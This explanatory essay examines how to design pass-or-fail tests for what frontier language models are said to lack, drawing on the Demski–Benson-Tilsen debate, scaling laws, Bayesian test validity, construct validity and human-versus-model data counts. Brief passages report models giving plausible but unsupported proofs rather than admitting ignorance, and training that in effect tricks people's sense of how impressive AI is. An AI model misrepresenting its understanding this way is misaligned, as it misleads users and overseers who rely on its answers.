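# Testing for what AI learning lacks: why a pass-or-fail test is hard to specify

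## What current AI is said to lack, and what a functional test is

A large language model is a computer program that predicts how text continues and can use those predictions to answer questions, write software and operate a computer. Researchers call the most capable ones frontier models. Many researchers say that frontier models lack some capacity or mechanism for learning that humans have, and that AI will need it before it can match people in every area. They disagree about what this missing ingredient is, and others in the field deny that there is one. A functional test is one way to make progress on the dispute. Someone writes down a task that a system with the ingredient should manage and a system without it should not, decides in advance what counts as success, and runs the systems on the task.

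### How a language model learns

A language model is a network of simple units. Each connection between units has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit influences the next. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them.

The first and largest stage is pretraining. The model receives a stretch of text from a very large corpus and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The training procedure then adjusts the weights slightly to make the token that actually came next more probable, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. The breadth of the text matters as well as the quantity. In *We are near the end of the exponential*, a February 2026 podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said that OpenAI's early GPT-1 was trained on a narrow body of fiction and generalised poorly to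 other writing. He said generalisation began with its successor, which was trained on a wide scrape of the web. He recalled giving a model a list of house sizes and prices and watching it complete the pattern, in effect doing a rough linear regression on numbers it had not seen before.

Reinforcement learning comes next, and much of it now uses tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems and code. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a 2025 written debate with Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, the AI researcher Abram Demski explains that the model attempts each task while writing out its reasoning at length, the developers keep the successful attempts, and further training makes similar reasoning more likely. Patel, in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), treats this as a way of using computing power to manufacture data, since the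 attempts that pass the check become training text. The method works only if the model already has some chance of finding a correct solution. According to Patel, this is why AI companies pay experts in one field after another to write worked examples.

A model's weights stay fixed after release, but it can still learn from what the user puts in the prompt, such as a few examples of an unfamiliar format or the manual for a new tool. Researchers call this in-context learning. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-3 first demonstrated it in 2020, and several systems can now hold one to two million tokens at a time. The model loses what it learned when the text leaves the prompt, unless the surrounding software has saved notes and loads them again.

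### The candidates

Current systems perform well on some difficult tasks, despite the complaints that follow. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the company's flagship model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a set of computer-use tasks, at roughly 40 minutes per task. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the same model needed fewer actions than the human baseline on the levels it completed in ARC-AGI-3, a collection of unfamiliar games. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had proved that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down. If the proof survives peer review, it resolves one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, according to Mondaq's *The Hornet Guide To AGI And AI Risk*.

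Data efficiency, also called sample efficiency, is how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. Patel treats it as the main thing current AI lacks. He estimates that a frontier model's training corpus contains close to a million times as many words as a person meets while growing up. His better argument is that a pretrained model still needs examples from hundreds of experts for each added skill, whereas an educated person does not need a hundred teachers to learn one more programming language. In Scientific American's *AI's Achilles Heel* (2025), Greg Kamradt, president of the ARC Prize Foundation, similarly defined artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual name for AI of broadly human ability, as a system that matches the learning efficiency of a human. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, made a related complaint on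 the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025: "These models somehow just generalize dramatically worse than people."

Concept construction means forming a concept that the learner neither already had nor was given, and being able to use it. Benson-Tilsen distinguishes ideas that a mind originates from ideas that it copies. A child, he says, mostly works out for itself what a chair is and only later learns the word, while a language model takes the concept from human writing. The idea need not be new to the world, since a learner who reinvents something independently has still originated it. Lee (2024), in *LLMs are much worse than humans at learning from experience*, claimed more narrowly that the models of that year seemed unable to learn a concept from the prompt if it was missing from their training data. Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, sets a much higher standard. *Google DeepMind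 CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed* quotes his 2025 remark that systems that play Go at champion level remain far from being able to invent Go, or to arrive at relativity from what Einstein knew.

Demski replies to Benson-Tilsen that current models are a little creative and will become more so. He cites an experiment in which a model that had seen only the inputs and outputs of an unnamed function could sometimes write the function's code. Benson-Tilsen responds that the model only connected a label to mental elements it already had. Both accept the result but disagree about whether it involves a new concept.

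The third candidate is continual learning, which is lasting learning from experience after training. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the ability to improve through sequential experience. The obstacle is catastrophic forgetting. A neural network stores what it has learned across all its weights, so adjusting them to learn something new disrupts what it learned before, often badly. Researchers first saw this in tiny networks more than 35 years ago, and according to Transformer it persists in large models. The human brain seems to avoid it by storing new memories quickly and with little overlap in the hippocampus, while the neocortex changes slowly.

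Developers can work around the problem by blending old data with the new, training a small set of additional weights on top of a frozen base model, or having the model look things up in an external store. None of these lets a model get better at a job the way a worker does. In his June 2025 post for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), Patel drew on more than a hundred hours of trying to build tools for his own production work, and blamed fundamental gaps in the models, not stodgy management, for the slow uptake of AI in large companies. His usual example is a video editor who, after six months, has learned his tastes and his audience's. A model might pick clips passably on its first day, but he has no way to coach it. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has founded a company with his former student Khurram Javed to build agents that learn continuously. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI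 Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, they argue that the world is so much more complex than any agent that the agent's approximations need constant updating. Sutton thinks language models represent about a quarter of intelligence, and that catastrophic forgetting is curable.

A system could have one of these capacities without the others, though people tend to discuss them together. It might learn a new rule from two examples in the prompt but lose it by the next session, or retain everything it learns but need ten thousand examples of each thing. Passing a test for one capacity therefore doesn't show that a system has the rest.

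### The view that scale and engineering suffice

Amodei has believed since 2017 in what he calls the "Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". On this view, clever new methods matter little. Progress depends on computing power, the quantity, quality and breadth of data, the length of training, an objective that keeps working at larger scales, and a couple of techniques that keep the computation numerically stable. He sees reinforcement learning repeating the history of pretraining, in which models start with narrow tasks and generalise once the range of tasks is wide enough.

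He told Patel that the difference in data efficiency is a genuine puzzle but probably does not matter. A human brain starts with structure that evolution gave it, while a language model starts from random numbers, so pretraining belongs somewhere between evolution and a lifetime's learning. In-context learning then does much of what learning on the job does for people. A programmer may take six months to get to know a company's code, while a model reads the code into its context and starts work. He thinks longer contexts are an engineering problem and that continual learning in the fuller sense has a good chance of arriving within a year or two. He said he did not know for sure whether the existing methods alone would be enough. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, quoted in Transformer, goes further and says that continued scaling will produce something indistinguishable from human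 continual learning.

Patel gave two replies in the interview. The first was that code is a special case, because a codebase already records most of what a newcomer has to learn, and few other jobs have such a record. The second was that context lengths had stayed in the same general range for about two years, and users reported worse performance with very long contexts. Amodei attributed this to training models on short contexts and then serving them with long ones. The first reply seems to me harder to answer, because nobody can put an unwritten preference into a prompt until someone has noticed it and written it down.

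### What a functional test is

In a functional test, the examiner states the condition for passing in advance and judges a system only by what it does on a task, not by how it does it. For example, a model with fixed weights and a good filing system passes a functional test of continual learning if it improves at a job over six months as a human employee does.

The research institute Epoch AI has built something close to such a test. In its *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026), models played an obscure card-driven board game 10 or 30 times. They had the rulebook, were encouraged to take notes, and were told to maximise their score on the last fifth of the playthroughs. A system that learns from experience should score higher in later games than in earlier ones. The models tested in July showed very little improvement, but Epoch reported in an October update that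 GPT-6 Astra reached a perfect score in more than half its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, which Epoch has since banned. A perfect score alone doesn't show whether practice produced it, so the condition for passing has to be based on the change between early and late play. By contrast, ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench*, which follows agents through very long runs on practical tasks, found steady improvement within runs, and a speed of learning that doubled about every three months across generations of models.

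Researchers can also look for an ingredient by inspecting a system's weights and the activity that passes through them. This works only if they know what the mechanism would look like, and nobody has a description of concept construction precise enough to search with. Continual learning is easier to check. The weights of a released model do not change, so it does not learn by updating them, but it may still achieve the same result with notes and a long context. Changing weights would not be enough to show continual learning either. Mint's *Who should be held liable for the harms of self-evolving AI?* (2026) describes a technique from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology by which a model writes its own training notes and updates its weights from them. A small model that had solved none of a set of puzzles went on to solve over 70% of them, but a gain on one set of puzzles does not establish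 a lasting ability to learn.

The remaining approach is to argue from a system's design, and here Patel offers the most exact case. He starts from the scaling law in DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla paper, which relates a model's prediction error L to its number of weights N and its number of training tokens D:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the error that remains however large N and D become, and A, B, α and β are constants that the researchers fitted to data. Because the terms add, enlarging the network can remove only the middle one. If a developer divides a computing budget optimally between N and D, the middle term equals β/α times the last term. An infinitely large network would therefore let the last term grow by a factor of at most 1 + β/α without raising the total error. With the paper's exponents, about 0.34 for α and 0.28 for β, that factor is 1.82, and the data requirement falls by a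 factor of 1.82^(1/0.28), or a little over eight. Patel rounds this to ten. He estimates that human learners are thousands to millions of times more efficient, and concludes that they follow a different curve.

The arithmetic is sound, but it covers only training under one recipe. It leaves out what a trained model learns from its prompt, where Amodei looks for efficient learning, and a different recipe could change the law's constants or its form. Benson-Tilsen makes a looser argument from design. He says that a strong mind needs several algorithmic ideas, that silicon does not contain them by default any more than a pile of steel is by default a bridge, and that there is no strong evidence that anyone has found most of them. Demski thinks developers can fix one shortcoming after another, because in capability research they can simply try again when an attempt fails.

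### Why people want one

That exchange shows why a test would be useful. Both men agree that current models do poorly on novel tasks and need far more data than people. Yet Benson-Tilsen gives the work of the leading companies less than a 4% chance of leading to AGI by 2030, and cites Demski's figure for AGI by that year as 60%. The public debate is no clearer. In September 2026 Greg Brockman of OpenAI welcomed an audience to the start of the AGI era while conceding that the term is a "gray, fuzzy thing", and three days later Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that AGI had already arrived, as Mondaq recounts. A condition fixed beforehand would at least make such claims definite enough to be judged right or wrong.

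Tests also guide research, because researchers trying to supply a missing ingredient need to know when they have succeeded. Sutskever expects an age of research from 2026 onward, after an age of scaling, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025). Google's Nested Learning, a design in which some weights change quickly and others slowly, drew wide attention in late 2025 as a step towards continual learning. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on the subject, told Transformer that it was probably "just making the model forget a little bit less". Google's benchmarks could not show whether he was right, because they measured retention and did not test whether the model could acquire new skills in real-world settings. Asawa and colleagues say that no high-quality benchmark for continual learning existed before theirs.

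A test could also give warning. Developers run safety checks before release, and those checks are informative because the weights stay the same afterwards. A system that kept learning could gain a dangerous ability in use, and a pre-release evaluation would describe the system only as it was when tested, as Mint points out. Epoch AI gives the same reason for wanting to know when models begin to learn from practice.

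A test meant to give warning has to detect the missing ingredient before its consequences are obvious, and sceptics have found it hard to name such a test. In *A Bear Case* (2025), Thane Ruthenis predicted that no known line of development would reach AGI, but added that the forecast might be invalid if machines solved mathematics. Readers asked what else would change his mind, and he listed some observations. One reader complained that these already amounted to AGI, with no intermediate steps. Another defended the list because people have repeatedly said that some task required general intelligence and then watched a machine do it without general intelligence.

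## From a named lack to a pass-or-fail condition

Abram Demski has used language models to study category theory, a very abstract branch of mathematics. In his 2025 dialogue with Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, he says that a model makes a good interactive textbook and that he finds no flaw in its explanations, but that it makes basic mistakes as soon as he asks it to apply the same knowledge in a somewhat new way. When he asks it to prove a new theorem, it usually gives a plausible argument that turns out to assume what it was supposed to prove. He compares this to students who have memorised the textbook and never done the exercises. The example shows how people usually come to notice a lack, but it is no guide to what current systems can do, because Demski was describing models from 2025 and earlier and had not yet put the category theory questions to models trained to reason at length.

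Teachers will recognise the student, but it is much harder to write an exam that this student must fail and a better one must pass. The examiner has to decide which questions are new enough and rule out other reasons for the mistakes. Demski suspects that one such reason is how models are trained. Developers train them to satisfy requests and rarely reward them for admitting that they don't know, so a model may understand what a valid proof step is and argue for the conclusion anyway.

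### An idea known by its examples

Benson-Tilsen calls the missing quality originariness, which means being the origin of one's own grasp of an idea, as a child is with chairs. He says he is referring to remembered episodes, rather than offering a definition an examiner could apply. In these episodes he thought hard and creatively, reflected on earlier thinking, or followed other people doing the same, in conversation, in historical records, or in the company of children coping with something radically new to them. He asks Demski to recall comparable episodes and then consider what engines drove the thinking, how those engines got there, and whether a given computer program is likely to contain them. His remarks about analogies and concepts are only hints for that exercise, and he admits that neither he nor Demski has yet grasped the basic thing they are trying to refer to.

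People can describe a lack through example episodes, much as doctors described many diseases by their typical cases long before they knew the causes. But two people who start from different episodes may be thinking of different things without realizing it.

The comments on Benson-Tilsen's *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* (2023) illustrate the difficulty. A reader asked Benson-Tilsen what a language model would have to do to change his mind. He answered that it would have to understand things deeply, so that it could find new instances of an idea, reshape the idea when given new constraints, and work out what new evidence implied for it. He predicted that someone would respond by showing him a model making an analogy, and said he wouldn't care.

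The reader tried to turn this into conditions. One was that a model should solve a mathematical problem by introducing a new definition that people find useful. Benson-Tilsen replied that he could write a short script to fill in a template, such as "a topological space where every subset with property P also has property Q", and that some of the results would probably be new and useful. Another condition was that a model should learn a concept missing from its training data and reason with it after a few examples. Benson-Tilsen guessed that models could already extract "red and smaller than a microwave" from two lists of objects, but this didn't impress him much because the concept only joins ideas the model already has.

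Benson-Tilsen then proposed a test in which developers would remove everything related to angular momentum (roughly, the quantity of rotation in a moving system) from a training corpus, train a model on the rest, and see whether it could answer questions about angular momentum after some examples and time to think. Another reader expected that a reasoning model, given several suitable problems, would manage this by identifying the combination of position and momentum that kept recurring. Benson-Tilsen later called his example underspecified. Modern textbooks define angular momentum with the cross product, a way of multiplying two vectors. If the developers leave the cross product in the corpus, the model starts with a tool that makes the discovery easier. If they delete it, a failure might show only that the model lacked the tool, although physicists had worked on angular momentum in detail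 well before anyone developed the cross product explicitly. He concluded that most concepts are spread across intellectual history, which leaves developers no obvious place to cut.

### Whether a benchmark could capture it

Benson-Tilsen also doubts that benchmarks (standard sets of tasks with a scoring rule) are the right tool. A benchmark generally needs short runs, tasks similar enough to form a set, and success that anyone can recognize. He thinks these features tend to occur together and that in practice nobody can build a benchmark without them. These features also make benchmarks a poor guide to general intelligence.

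He supports this with a comparison to evolution. Natural selection acts on an organism's whole life, so it can favour a mutation that improves thinking only over twenty years as readily as one that improves a half-second reaction. Machine-learning researchers optimise mostly for single executions of a task, and they test their ideas in small training runs. Benson-Tilsen therefore expects their systems to be strong on short, checkable, repetitive work, which is what benchmarks test, and weak elsewhere. In a comment on his 2023 post he went further, saying that developers in effect train AI to trick people's sense of how impressive it is, because they train it on what people can easily check.

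Demski accepted the comparison and the lopsidedness that follows from it, but he disagreed with Benson-Tilsen about what researchers can test. Benson-Tilsen asked whether Demski's disappointing conversation about category theory had been a test. Demski said it had, and that researchers could turn it into a benchmark.

Demski's conversation could be turned into a fixed exam, but the conversion would change it. In conversation, he can base each question on the last answer and judge the replies using his knowledge of the subject. Once he fixes the questions and writes a marking scheme, the exam becomes shorter, more legible and more uniform, and developers can train models on similar questions. Benson-Tilsen's argument is therefore strong against cheap, fixed benchmarks but much weaker against an expert who examines a system for a month. Short runs and uniform tasks save money, but a functional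 test needs neither. Epoch AI's board-game test and ByteDance Seed's EdgeBench already use longer runs. Legibility is harder to give up, because someone must be able to check whether a system has passed. An examiner can relax it only so far, for instance by letting a panel of experts decide.

### Cherry-picking and prediction

Demski's main objection is that the choice of what to test may be cherry-picked. People have drawn many lines around "creativity", "fluid intelligence" or "originariness" to separate current AI from human minds. Whoever draws such a line, he says, risks choosing whatever machines haven't done yet and treating it as fundamental. He likens this to the "god of the gaps", the habit of crediting God with whatever science has not yet explained. The terms are loose enough to allow this. If "human knowledge" means everything people have written down, even a calculator is creative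 when it multiplies two numbers nobody has multiplied before. Demski rejects that reading, but he sees no clear standard for telling true innovation from applying existing knowledge, so critics can always call an innovation obvious in retrospect.

He prefers to split creativity into several properties, most of which come in degrees: how well a system combines the concepts it has learned, how well it forms new ones from context, and whether it ever innovates. He grants that people sometimes have to move the goalposts, and that anyone surprised by language models should take an interest in what the models can't do. When he considers those limits himself, he thinks of ways to overcome them by building on language models.

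Benson-Tilsen had claimed that even a language model in continual training would not pick up new analogies and create new concepts as quickly as people do. Demski asked why he believed this, what it led him to predict, and whether someone could build a benchmark of analogies to show it.

Benson-Tilsen made predictions about new mathematical concepts, insightful science and training on far less data, but he objected to the demand for them. He thinks asking for predictions is bad when people do it to avoid understanding an unclear claim on its own terms. In a comment on his 2023 post, he argued that people constantly and rightly rely on judgements they could not state precisely enough to settle a bet, such as when courts infer criminal intent or when anyone decides what is interesting or worth doing. He thinks he should be able to say "you can tell that these AIs don't understand stuff" and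 start a conversation from there. His critics instead want a minimal example that they will have to agree can be judged, and that won't turn out to be common in the training data or easy to do without creativity.

In his example, he predicts that no system will soon match current models after training on much less data. Someone then trains a small model on a large model's internal activations and announces that the small model needed little data. By that standard, he says, copying the large model's weights would count as training on no data. The result satisfies the wording of his prediction but not its intent, and if he says so, people will accuse him of changing the test after the fact.

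He is right about the trap, and right that people can judge whether something is present before they can define it. His comparison with the courts is weaker. Jurors can infer intent from conduct because they have spent their lives among people, and the defendant is a person. Benson-Tilsen argues in *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* that this kind of inference fails for language models. A person who utters certain sentences about category theory almost certainly has what he calls an "intuitive physics" of the mathematical objects, and can recognise the structure in a new setting or drop one of its properties and sense what still holds. The same sentences from a language model don't imply any of this. But if fluent output can mislead observers, so can clumsy output, by hiding understanding that is there, so "you can tell" is weaker evidence about a model than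 about a defendant. Courts also don't rely on one observer's impression of intent, since they hear both sides and make jurors deliberate.

Demski's charge of cherry-picking has a weakness too. Anyone who tests for a missing ingredient has to choose something that current systems do badly, since a task they all pass cannot support the claim that they lack anything. The choice is arbitrary only if that failure is the sole reason for it. Benson-Tilsen has another reason, his account of how children learn, which does not depend on what machines have failed at. Demski's request for predictions is better justified, because a claim that is compatible with every result gives nobody a reason to plan differently. Benson-Tilsen could say which results would count against his idea, and how heavily, without reducing the idea to those predictions.

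An exchange among readers of the dialogue shows how making a claim testable can narrow it. One reader thought that the clearest lack in the models of 2025 was agency, by which he meant competence at getting things done. He cited a model that ran a vending-machine business badly and others that struggled to finish a Pokémon game. A second reader asked for a version of the claim that did not depend on poor vision, which hampers models at Pokémon, or on poor motivation and a tendency to be talked into bad deals, which had ruined the vending business. The first reader replied that he would change his mind if models could complete realistic software tasks that take a skilled person more than 8 to 16 hours, and said he had already offered to bet on it. Someone can check that condition, but it concerns programming and no longer covers running a vending-machine business.

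The dialogue ended with the two men still disagreeing about what "creative" means. Demski had lowered his probability of an intelligence explosion before 2030 from about 50% to about 30%. He did this after reading Benson-Tilsen's post and thinking through the next few years step by step, without any test result to go on.

### The missing update

If a machine passes a test whose conditions are no longer in dispute, observers will conclude that the machine is more intelligent than they thought. Benson-Tilsen says they should also conclude, though most don't, that the behaviour requires less general intelligence than they thought. He calls this the missing update.

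Chess is the older case. Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, three founders of AI research, wrote in 1958 that anyone who devised a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual endeavour. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter predicted that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have general intelligence, and might say that it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. It searched enormous numbers of move sequences in parallel and scored the positions with rules its engineers had worked out. It could not discuss poetry, and its win showed that a machine could play chess at that level without general intelligence.

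Benson-Tilsen gives a deliberately silly modern version. Someone has never heard of search engines and doesn't know that people wrote the text on the screen. After a few keystrokes, the computer produces a poem as good as one by the American poet Billy Collins, which looks to this person like a great leap in the machine's abilities.

Demski agrees with something like the missing update. He had expected conversation as fluent as that of today's models to come with much more actual understanding, and he was surprised that it didn't. But he leaves open the possibility that the abilities he expected do belong with fluent conversation and are arriving later, just as the first aeroplanes were poor aeroplanes. If so, the old intuition about what conversation requires was right, and the only mistake was to expect everything at once. Deep Blue's successors at chess did not grow into general intelligences,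 which supports Benson-Tilsen's view, but unlike today's models, they were not trained on most of what people have written.

A sceptic can abuse the missing update by using it to dismiss any pass. A little probability theory distinguishes legitimate uses from evasive ones.

### What a pass is worth

A test isolates an ingredient X if systems with X nearly always pass and systems without X nearly always fail. Let p be the probability, before the test, that a system has X. Let a be the pass rate among systems with X, and b the pass rate among systems without it. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that a system has X once it has passed:

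P(X | pass) = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

Suppose that p is 50% and a is 90%. Out of 200 systems, 100 have X, and 90 of those pass. If b is 60%, another 60 systems pass without X. Of the 150 systems that pass, 90 have X, so a pass raises the probability that a system has X only from 50% to 60%. If b is 5%, only 5 systems pass without X, and a pass raises the probability to 90/95, or about 95%. The task may look equally impressive in both cases, but the results differ only because of how often a system can succeed without X.

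With b at 60%, 10 systems with X and 40 without it fail, so a failure lowers the probability that a system has X from 50% to 20%. A failure on this test is therefore much more informative than a pass. Most entrance requirements work this way, screening out the unqualified without certifying anyone.

Nobody knows b in advance. Suppose a sceptic gives a system a 10% chance of having X and thinks b is equally likely to be 5% or 60%. If the system passes, his probability for X should rise to about 24%, and his probability that b is 60% should rise from 50% to about 82%. He mainly concludes that the test was poor, and his reasoning is correct. An optimist with the same doubt about b who starts at 60% for X should rise to about 81%, so the two still disagree widely after seeing the same result.

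If the sceptic had committed to a b of 5% before the test, the pass would have raised his credence from 10% to 67%. A sceptic who downgrades a test after a pass is moving the goalposts only if he endorsed it beforehand. Both sides should therefore write down their estimates of b and the condition for passing before anyone runs the test.

They can estimate a from people, if they agree that people have the ingredient. To estimate b, they need systems that everyone agrees lack it, such as Benson-Tilsen's template script. If a script that fills in blanks can satisfy "introduces a new and useful definition", then b is too high for that condition. Although Benson-Tilsen distrusts operational tests, he responded to the reader's proposal with the right kind of check.

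The calculation treats X as something a system either has or lacks. Demski thinks that creativity comes in degrees, and Benson-Tilsen later moved closer to this view, saying that AI might plausibly show a partial, impoverished form of originary concept formation. If so, X has to mean having at least a certain amount of the ingredient, and the examiner has to specify that amount.

### Construct validity

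Psychologists faced the same problem when testing people. An employer can validate a typing test by comparing scores with typing on the job, but no comparable measure exists for anxiety or intelligence. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl asked how to validate a test of such an attribute, which they called a construct. They argued that a construct gets its meaning from a network of laws that connect it to other constructs and, at some points, to observations. The tester derives predictions from this network and checks them. For example, groups expected to differ in the attribute should have different scores, and an experience expected to change the attribute should change the scores. Successful predictions increase confidence in both the test and the theory, but a failed prediction does not by itself show whether the test, the theory or the design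 of the experiment is at fault.

This partly supports each side of the dispute. Benson-Tilsen need not supply one operational criterion for originariness, since Cronbach and Meehl were writing about attributes that have none. But they also required that some part of the network be tied to observation and that the steps of inference be public. So private memories of hard thinking can't validate a test of a construct, though they can suggest the construct. A network for originariness might include the claims that an originary learner needs few examples, applies an idea in unfamiliar settings, and revises it under new constraints, and that these abilities rise and fall together across systems. If a system appeared to have one ability without the others, either the test for that ability would be passing systems that lack it, or originariness would not be a single thing.

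Cronbach and Meehl do not give a number at which a test becomes valid, and some of their methods need large samples of people. But there are few frontier models, and their design and training are so similar that two abilities may be correlated across them for that reason alone. Evidence gathered on people also doesn't automatically apply to models. A category theory exam may be a valid test of students' understanding because students who can answer the questions generally have the rest of the understanding too. Benson-Tilsen's broken inference is the claim that this does not hold for language models.

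### Block's look-up table

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that sets a limit on what any test of behaviour can prove. He was arguing against the idea behind the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden machine and tries to tell whether it is a person. Suppose the test lasts an hour. Programmers write out every conversation that fits into an hour and in which the machine's replies are sensible, whatever the judge types. When the judge types a message, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with that message and types the reply recorded there. When the judge responds, the machine finds a conversation that begins with all three messages, and so on until the hour is up. The machine passes, but all it does is look up replies. Block says that it has the intelligence of a toaster, and that whatever intelligence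 it displays belongs to its programmers.

The construction works for any finite test of behaviour. A large enough table could contain the replies of a pupil gradually learning a new subject, or of a mathematician coming up with a new concept. So no such test can guarantee that a system has a particular internal ingredient, and Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it. For some purposes, how the system produces its behaviour doesn't matter. A developer who wants to know whether a system will acquire dangerous skills in use has as much reason to worry if those skills come from a table as if the system learns them.

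Block's argument doesn't show that passing is weak evidence. His machine only has to be logically possible, not buildable, because his argument concerns what intelligence is. An examiner is concerned with b, which depends on the systems that might actually be tested. If a conversation could sensibly continue in ten ways at each of 100 points, a complete look-up table would need 10^100 entries, and the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. Such a table therefore contributes practically nothing to b in a long, open-ended examination. But for a fixed list of 500 questions, the table needs only 500 rows, and anyone who has seen the questions can build it.

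## What counts as data when people and machines are compared

People disagree about what to count as data when testing data efficiency, even though it looks like the easiest of the proposed missing ingredients to test because they already argue about it in numbers. A test compares how much data a person and a machine each need to reach a set level of performance, and the choice of what to count can reverse the result. If only words count, a child manages with hundreds of thousands of times less data than a language model, but a person has had about a thousand times more data than the model by adulthood if everything that reaches the eyes is included.

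### The million-fold gap and a reply

In his June 2026 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel assumes that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, which comes to about 200 million tokens between birth and adulthood. He puts the training data of frontier models at tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, and so estimates a nearly million-fold gap. A student might also do a textbook problem only once or twice, while a model trained by reinforcement learning makes hundreds or thousands of attempts at each task. He finds the same gap in robotics. A person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control within hours, but AI systems trained on millions of hours of recorded demonstrations still cannot carry out complex, open-ended tasks with one.

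A LessWrong post from the same month argues that most of the gap disappears when examined closely. Its author says that people start a task with knowledge that an untrained network has to learn from scratch, and that children hear words alongside sights, sounds and touch. The brain also has around 150 trillion connections, perhaps 15 times the rumoured size of one of the largest frontier models, and bigger networks need less data (although the scaling law limits this saving). Developers have had little reason to reduce the data they use while unused text was plentiful. The author thinks that a few algorithms account for the rest of the gap, that researchers roughly know how to build them, and that most of them would save data by using more computing power.

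Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies how brain-like AI might work, agreed in the comments that the comparison is hard to pin down, but he still believes the brain is much more data-efficient than existing deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks). The post had given the data gap as his reason for expecting someone to discover a far better algorithm. Byrnes said his guess about how little computing power human-level AI will need rests mainly on his estimate of how much computation the brain does.

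### Counting words

A common estimate is that a child has heard about 100 million words by age 12. A model trained on 20 trillion tokens has had 200,000 times as much language if each token counts as a word, or about 150,000 times as much if a word is 1.3 tokens.

The number of words a person hears while growing up is uncertain. *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (Frank, 2026) puts young children's input at between 100,000 and a million words a month. If that rate continued, a child would hear between 14 and 144 million words by age 12. The LessWrong author extrapolates from a 2017 study of young children and gets tens of millions by that age, but *Once Upon a Time* (2025) extrapolates from the same study and gets 100 million to a billion by age 13. *Human-like fleeting memory improves language learning but impairs reading time prediction* (2025)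 uses a round figure of 100 million by age 12, and *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) cites 350 million by college age.

The LessWrong author lists open models trained on roughly 15 to 40 trillion tokens. *Baby Scale* (Feng, Tan and Frank, 2026) compares 10 to 100 million words for a young child with 1 to 10 trillion for a model, so the ratio could be anywhere from 10,000 to a million. Patel's own inputs give a ratio of 50,000 for a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, and a million only for a corpus of 200 trillion. His headline figure is therefore at the high end, but by all of these counts the child learns from far less data than the model.

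However, a ratio of total data measures data efficiency only if the two learners have reached the same level, and they have not. A frontier model can answer questions about tax law that a 12-year-old cannot. Language models were already better than people at predicting the next token by 2022, according to the LessWrong author, so perhaps no amount of reading would let a person match them at that task.

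*Reading Without a Reader* (2026) uses a narrower target, the ability to tell a grammatical sentence from an ungrammatical one. After training on about 300 billion tokens, more than 2,000 times the number of words a 13-year-old has encountered, the larger of two small models chose the grammatical sentence 80.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The paper calls the comparison with children illustrative, because children hear speech addressed to them in situations they can see and take part in, while the model was trained on text written for adults.

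### Counting what reaches the senses

One commenter on the LessWrong post tried to count all the data a person receives through the senses before adulthood. The senses gather about 10^9 bits a second, and a person is awake for about 4 × 10^8 seconds in that time, so the total is about 4 × 10^17 bits. The comment gives the waking time in hours, but the unit should be seconds, since 16 waking hours a day for 18 years is 3.8 × 10^8 seconds. Storing a token takes about 16 bits, so a model trained on 20 trillion tokens has received 3.2 × 10^14 bits. By this count, the person has had about 1,250 times as much data as the model.

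The rate comes from *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024), which estimates that one cone, a light-sensitive cell in the eye, can transmit about 270 bits a second. An eye has 6 million cones, which gives 1.6 × 10^9 bits a second. But this is the capacity of the cones, and much less reaches the brain. The retina compresses the signal at least tenfold before it enters the optic nerve, which can carry at most 10^8 bits a second. The LessWrong author uses an estimate of about 10^7 bits a second for the human retina's actual output, based on recordings from guinea-pig cells.

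Zheng and Meister also reviewed decades of other people's measurements and competition records to estimate how fast people can take in information and act on it. They found a rate of about 10 bits a second across many activities. In one competition, players study a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solve it blindfolded. The cube has about 2^65 arrangements, so a player who studies it for 5.5 seconds takes in about 12 bits a second.

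The table applies each rate to the same person, from birth to age 18, and the same model, trained on 20 trillion tokens.

| What counts as the person's data | Total in bits | Comparison with the model |
|---|---|---|
| Output of the cones, at 10^9 bits a second | 4 × 10^17 | Person has 1,250 times more |
| Capacity of the optic nerve, at 10^8 bits a second | 4 × 10^16 | Person has 125 times more |
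| Estimated output of the retina, at 10^7 bits a second | 4 × 10^15 | Person has about 12 times more |
| Information the person can act on, at 10 bits a second | 4 × 10^9 | Model has 80,000 times more |
| Words heard and read, at 200 million tokens | 3.2 × 10^9 | Model has 100,000 times more |

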